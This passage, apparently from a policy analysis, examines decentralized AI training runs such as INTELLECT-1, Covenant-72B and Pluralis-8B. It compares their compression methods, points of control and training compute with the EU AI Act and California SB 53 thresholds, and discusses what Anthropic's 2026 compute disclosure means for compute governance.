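These benefits are uneven. INTELLECT-1's data, code and checkpoints were public, but a company with a single data center could publish the same things. Protection against stripped safeguards requires weights that nobody can extract, and Long left the design of such a system to later work. INTELLECT-1 lacked this protection because Prime Intellect published the weights. The argument about racing depends on a pool of contributors being able to assemble more compute than the largest company. Long also offers no way to weigh these benefits against the risk of a model that nobody can turn off.

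Prime Intellect coordinated the nodes that trained INTELLECT-1 and could pause them all during the run. A public dashboard let anyone follow the training, and a government that wanted to stop it would have known which company to contact. In principle, the contributors could have continued without the company because every node held a copy of the model, but they would have needed a new coordinator. Once the weights were public, nobody could recall them, as with any open-weight model.

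Prime Intellect's approval of contributors was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Most of the 26 names in Jaghouar and colleagues' acknowledgements are online handles, and a know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require more identification than a handle.

Later projects dropped even this check. In April 2025, Prime Intellect opened the training of *INTELLECT-2* to contributors it had not approved. The next month, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) described how people pre-trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model without having to get approval or identify themselves.

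However, removing every gatekeeper has proved difficult. The system in *Agora* (2026) has no leader during training, but an "Authorizer" checks each node's hardware, connection and software before admitting it. Whoever runs the Authorizer could presumably refuse new nodes, and a run that loses nodes without replacing them will eventually stall.

### Prime Intellect's case, and the comparison with Bitcoin

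Prime Intellect sees the concentration of computing power that regulators rely on as a danger in itself. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that as training costs rise, computing power and research ability collect in a few companies and states. They grant that centralization is efficient and makes coordination easier, but they warn that it creates points of control that someone could capture or misuse. They see open-source AI as the best counterweight, though it lacks the compute to match the leading labs. Pooling hardware from around the world could supply that compute.

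Compute governance needs points of control, which conflicts with the aims of decentralization. A government could use the same control to stop a reckless developer or to favor a friendly one. Kryś and colleagues take some benefits of decentralization seriously, including protection against concentrated power and training on private data that never leaves its owner, but they take no position on whether it is good overall. INTELLECT-1 did little to resolve the conflict, because one company kept control even though the hardware was spread out.

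Jaghouar and colleagues cite Bitcoin as evidence that pooling could reach the necessary scale. Bitcoin's network, which pays people called miners to run computers that secure the currency, grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years. They suggest that, with the right incentives, community-pooled AI training could exceed the capacity of any centralized facility. Long likewise compares Bitcoin's roughly 17 gigawatts in 2022 with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024.

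The figure for Bitcoin is sound, and even conservative. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimates that mining used 138 terawatt-hours a year as of June 2024, an average of nearly 16 gigawatts. By December 2025, the annual rate had reached about 190 terawatt-hours, or about 22 gigawatts, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

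But Bitcoin miners use machines built for one calculation, which can't train a language model. Those machines also barely need to communicate, unlike machines training a model together. An AI pool would have to buy the same scarce chips as the big companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that all of Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2024 had a combined power capacity of only slightly more than 10 gigawatts. A pool with as much power capacity as Bitcoin's would have needed more than all of those chips.

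INTELLECT-1 also lacked the payments that made Bitcoin grow. Its contributors donated their compute, and Prime Intellect listed economic incentives among its plans. A closer precedent is Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers for protein research. At its peak in March 2020, it reached 1.2 exaFLOPS, or 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. Long puts Meta's planned H100s at about 350 exaFLOPS and concludes that volunteers alone can't keep up.

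Control of Bitcoin mining also became concentrated as the network grew. Fortune (2021), citing research by the economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar, reported that the top 10 percent of miners controlled 90 percent of mining capacity and that about 50 miners controlled half of it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that three manufacturers supplied over 99 percent of the mining hardware. The 49 firms it surveyed accounted for nearly half the network's computing power. If paid AI training developed in the same way, regulators could again focus on a few large operators and chipmakers, and Prime Intellect would have failed to prevent the concentration it objects to.

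Bitcoin's history is more worrying on the question of shutdown. China banned mining in June 2021, and its measured share of the network fell to zero in July. By the end of the year, its share was back to roughly a fifth, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. The government could not keep profitable machines within its own borders switched off for even six months, and the network kept running elsewhere during that time.

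## How far decentralized training has grown, set against the legal thresholds

After INTELLECT-1, several groups trained larger models over the internet, and some let anyone with suitable hardware join. How much these runs matter for regulation depends partly on how much computation they used, because two laws now impose duties based on fixed compute thresholds.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on where the chips are, so splitting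 a run among many sites doesn't change whether it crosses them.

### Reinforcement learning on strangers' machines

Prime Intellect's next model avoided much of the communication problem by using a different kind of training. INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, started from QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Prime Intellect tried to improve it through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. One cycle went like this:

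1. Contributors' machines downloaded the current weights and generated 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems.
2. Software scored the answers, for example by running the programs against tests.
3. Trusted validators checked that the contributors had used the right model.
4. A central cluster updated the weights to make the better answers to each problem more likely, then sent the new weights out.

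Because contributors exchanged no gradients, they only had to download 62 gigabytes of weights, which took 14 minutes on average, and send back files of answers. They could also keep working during the download, because answers from a model two updates old are still useful for training. Prime Intellect found that generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the weights, so more than 80 percent of the computation suited slow connections and mixed hardware.

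Because the work came from strangers, each machine attached a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to its answers so that validators could detect cheating. A validator could check the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the machine had generated the answer, because a model can process a finished text all at once but must generate it one token at a time.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. It gained 2.2 points on the 2024 AIME, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem mathematics competition. It also gained 1.7 points on a programming benchmark, 0.5 on graduate-level science and 0.1 on the 2025 AIME, but lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. Prime Intellect acknowledges that large general improvements were hard to get because QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning. The model also failed to learn to keep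 its reasoning to a requested length, one of the training goals. The run showed that decentralized training works, but gave little evidence that it can make a good model much better.

Although Prime Intellect was founded on decentralized training, it then went back to a centralized setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger run of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs.

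### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was the largest of the later pre-training runs. Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times INTELLECT-1's total. Contributors needed no approval and earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. At least 70 took part over the run, and about 17 contributed to an average round.

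Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, before sharing its pseudo-gradient. INTELLECT-1's nodes had sent every number in 8 bits. Covenant's software sent only the largest numbers. It cut the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values, kept the 64 largest in each block and quantized those to 2 bits. The receiver also had to know where each value belonged, and giving a position among 4,096 takes 12 bits, since 2^12 = 4,096. The saving is therefore:

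- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits.
- Uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits.
- Ratio: 131,072 / 896 = 146.

For the whole model, one pseudo-gradient shrinks to about 2 gigabytes. INTELLECT-1's took up 10 gigabytes, for a model one-seventh the size.

This method left out more than 98 percent of the values in each round. To avoid losing them for good, each participant stored what it hadn't sent and added 95 percent of it to its next pseudo-gradient. Small changes in the same direction would eventually add up to one large enough to send.

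The saving was smaller than the comparison between 2 and 10 gigabytes suggests. In INTELLECT-1's ring, each node sent and received almost 20 gigabytes, however many took part. Covenant's participants each uploaded one 2-gigabyte file to cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's. With the maximum of 20 contributors, each downloaded 38 gigabytes per round. Covenant's method greatly reduces uploads, which are usually slower than downloads on a home connection, but each added participant increases the amount everyone else must download.

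Lidin and colleagues report that communication added an average of 70 seconds per round, for a compute utilization of 94.5 percent. They give this figure for connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. However, uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second would take 145 seconds, so either the participants had faster connections or some of the transfer happened outside the 70 seconds.

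Covenant-72B was also a much better model than INTELLECT-1. It scored 67.1 on MMLU without worked examples, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than two conventionally trained models of similar size, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B (65.6) and LLM360's K2 (65.5), but lower than both on HellaSwag.

Lidin and colleagues caution that these models differ in their data, training recipes and number of tokens. The timing of the gains also calls for caution, because Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both conventional models, before the team switched to higher-quality data for roughly the last 1 percent of training. About a quarter of that data was instruction examples. LLaMA-2-70B was also more than two and a half years old by the time Covenant-72B matched it.

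Contributors didn't need anyone's approval, but few people could afford to join. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, who works on a rival system at the startup Macrocosmos, says in *Orion-100B* that renting these costs about $50 an hour, and calls the arrangement permissionless in the protocol but not in participation.

The run still had points of control. A validator tested whether each update lowered the model's error and chose which updates to use. All the updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. A government trying to interrupt the run could have started with Cloudflare, although the participants might have moved to another provider.

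### Splitting the model among smaller machines

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both required each participant to hold a full copy of the model. Pluralis Research removed that requirement with Pluralis-8B, which it trained from May 14 to June 23, 2026. It divided the model's layers into seven consecutive stages. Each machine held one stage and passed its intermediate results to a machine holding the next. These results would normally be too large for a home internet connection, so Pluralis made them 100 times smaller. With these changes, a participant needed only one high-end gaming graphics card.

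According to *Agora*, 330 contributor nodes joined over the 40 days, with about 60 connected at a time. Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55 percent of the nodes. For each unit of theoretical computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralized cluster of H100s. It kept running through 607 departures, some by machines that later rejoined.

But the volunteers had help from Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines. Those machines supplied 30 percent of the pooled computing power. Pluralis also kept four more nodes in each of the five middle stages. The final model's error was close to that of a centralized reference run, but the reference used the same compression and covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore measures the effect of unreliable machines on learning, but not any harm from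 the compression.

Pluralis admitted people from 208 of the 612 internet addresses that requests to join came from, and rejected the others mostly because the run was full. Still, only tens of addresses were active on a typical day, so the unused supply of computing power was tiny compared with a large data center.

Orion-100B had more parameters than any of these models but used far less compute. Macrocosmos started training it in 2026 on 48 A100 chips in five American data centers, and stopped after about two days because of the cost. By then the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B used. At the run's average of 9,000 tokens per second, 1 trillion tokens would take three and a half years. Cruz presents Orion-100B as a test of whether the system works at this size, and leaves outside contributors for later. The run is closer to multi-datacenter training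 than to training by a pool of independent parties.

### The runs against the thresholds

The table also includes Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the startup Nous Research. Its first published version had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, yet it scored 24.2 on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' test, no better than guessing. The compute figures are 6 × parameters × tokens, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis measured itself.

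| Run | Date | Who supplied the chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold (10^25) | Share of SB 53 threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Oct.–Nov. 2024 | Approved contributors | 6.0 × 10^22 | 1/170 | 1/1,700 |
| Consilience, first version | 2025 | Approved contributors | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/35 | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | Anyone with eight B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/21 | 1/210 |
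| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | Pluralis and volunteers | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/320 | 1/3,200 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | Macrocosmos's test network | 6.6 × 10^20 | 1/15,000 | 1/150,000 |

INTELLECT-2 is missing because Prime Intellect gives no total for its reinforcement learning, and Alibaba had already done the earlier training.

None of the runs in the table came close to either threshold, so none has tested the laws. If a run did cross one, a regulator would still have to find out about it. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Rahman (2026) warns that distributed training could exploit a gap in registration rules and recommends measures to close it, including chip tracking and whistleblowing.

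Clark's forecasts of model size were fairly accurate. In December 2024 he predicted a distributed training run with 30 billion parameters by April 2025. INTELLECT-2 began that month, and Clark counted the prediction as confirmed. That is fair if reinforcement learning on an existing model counts, since INTELLECT-2 was not trained from scratch. He then predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. He was right about that too, because Epoch AI's article of December 29 describes Covenant-72B as already in training, although the model came out three months later.

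However, parameter count is a poor guide to where a model stands against the legal thresholds. Orion-100B has ten times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 but used about a ninetieth of the compute.

### Whether the growth will last

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training had recently grown about fivefold a year. The largest decentralized runs still used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI did not expect it to catch up this decade.

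The later runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 16 months later, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than at the frontier. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B used less compute than INTELLECT-1. Had compute grown 20-fold a year from INTELLECT-1 onward, a run in December 2026 would have used about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. The fivefold rate is based on only two runs, and one large project could change it. But the 20-fold rate is high in large part because the projects of 2020 were so small.

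When the laws might apply depends on the growth rate. If compute grows 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a decentralized run would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. With fivefold annual growth, those dates would be early 2028 and mid-2029.

Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will be the obstacle. It estimated that stronger compression could allow 64 times INTELLECT-1's compute, and that transferring data during training could allow another fourfold increase. Together these would permit about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the techniques are untested in combination and adding nodes makes learning less efficient. Epoch AI was less sure that decentralized projects could gather enough chips, so it looked at what other pooled networks had managed:

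- Folding@home's volunteers reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at their peak, by Epoch AI's figure. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU threshold but below California's.
- Bitcoin's mining equipment and sites are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

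Epoch AI concluded from these cases that decentralized runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they did then, and that the fast growth could last three to six years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because at 20-fold growth a year, runs would reach a 50-fold increase in 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase in 2.8.

Epoch AI's estimate of the existing network's throughput also looks high. It put Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times below a leading data center. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply about 6,200 rounds of 21 minutes each, or 91 days. Average throughput was therefore closer to 6 × 10^16 operations per second, about 5,000 times below the data center.

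Money may be less of a barrier to reaching the EU threshold than these gaps suggest. Seventeen participants each renting eight B200s for $50 an hour would pay about $1.9 million in total over 91 days. At the same efficiency, 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $39 million and 10^26 about $390 million. Kryś and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that the main decentralized training startups had raised a combined $145 million. That was enough for a run above the EU threshold, though no single startup had more than $50 million and the startups had other uses for the money. The actual cost would be higher, because these estimates leave out rejected work, staff, failed runs and the learning penalty.

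### Leading models below 10^26

These comparisons rest on the assumption that the most capable models use far more compute than either threshold. That assumption weakened on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A Chinese-language report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes a similar statement by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who added that many of the models had used far less and that outsiders often overestimate the figure. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish also clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning.

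California's threshold therefore misses some of the models it seems meant to catch. Three years after American officials first set a threshold of 10^26, better methods had let a leading company advance the frontier without crossing it. Anthropic may still have duties under SB 53, because "most" allows for larger models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the forum post, guesses that the company's biggest models exceed it. The EU threshold is ten times lower and may well cover the models that California's misses, but Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit on their compute, so we can't tell from it whether they cross the EU threshold.

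The disclosure also changes the estimate of how far behind decentralized training is. Covenant-72B used about 1/210 of 10^26 operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models used at most 210 times as much training compute. Epoch AI's 1,000-fold gap is a different measure because it compared decentralized runs with the largest frontier runs. The gap in ability is much wider than you would expect from either number, since Covenant-72B only roughly matched a Meta model from 2023. Anthropic got far more from its compute by using methods that outsiders don't fully know. If those methods spread, decentralized groups could build much stronger models without more chips.

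backslashN sees this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, called Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the sooner an unwatched cluster becomes large enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. By his estimate, a model at the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would still take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. That is about 200 times what Covenant-72B used.
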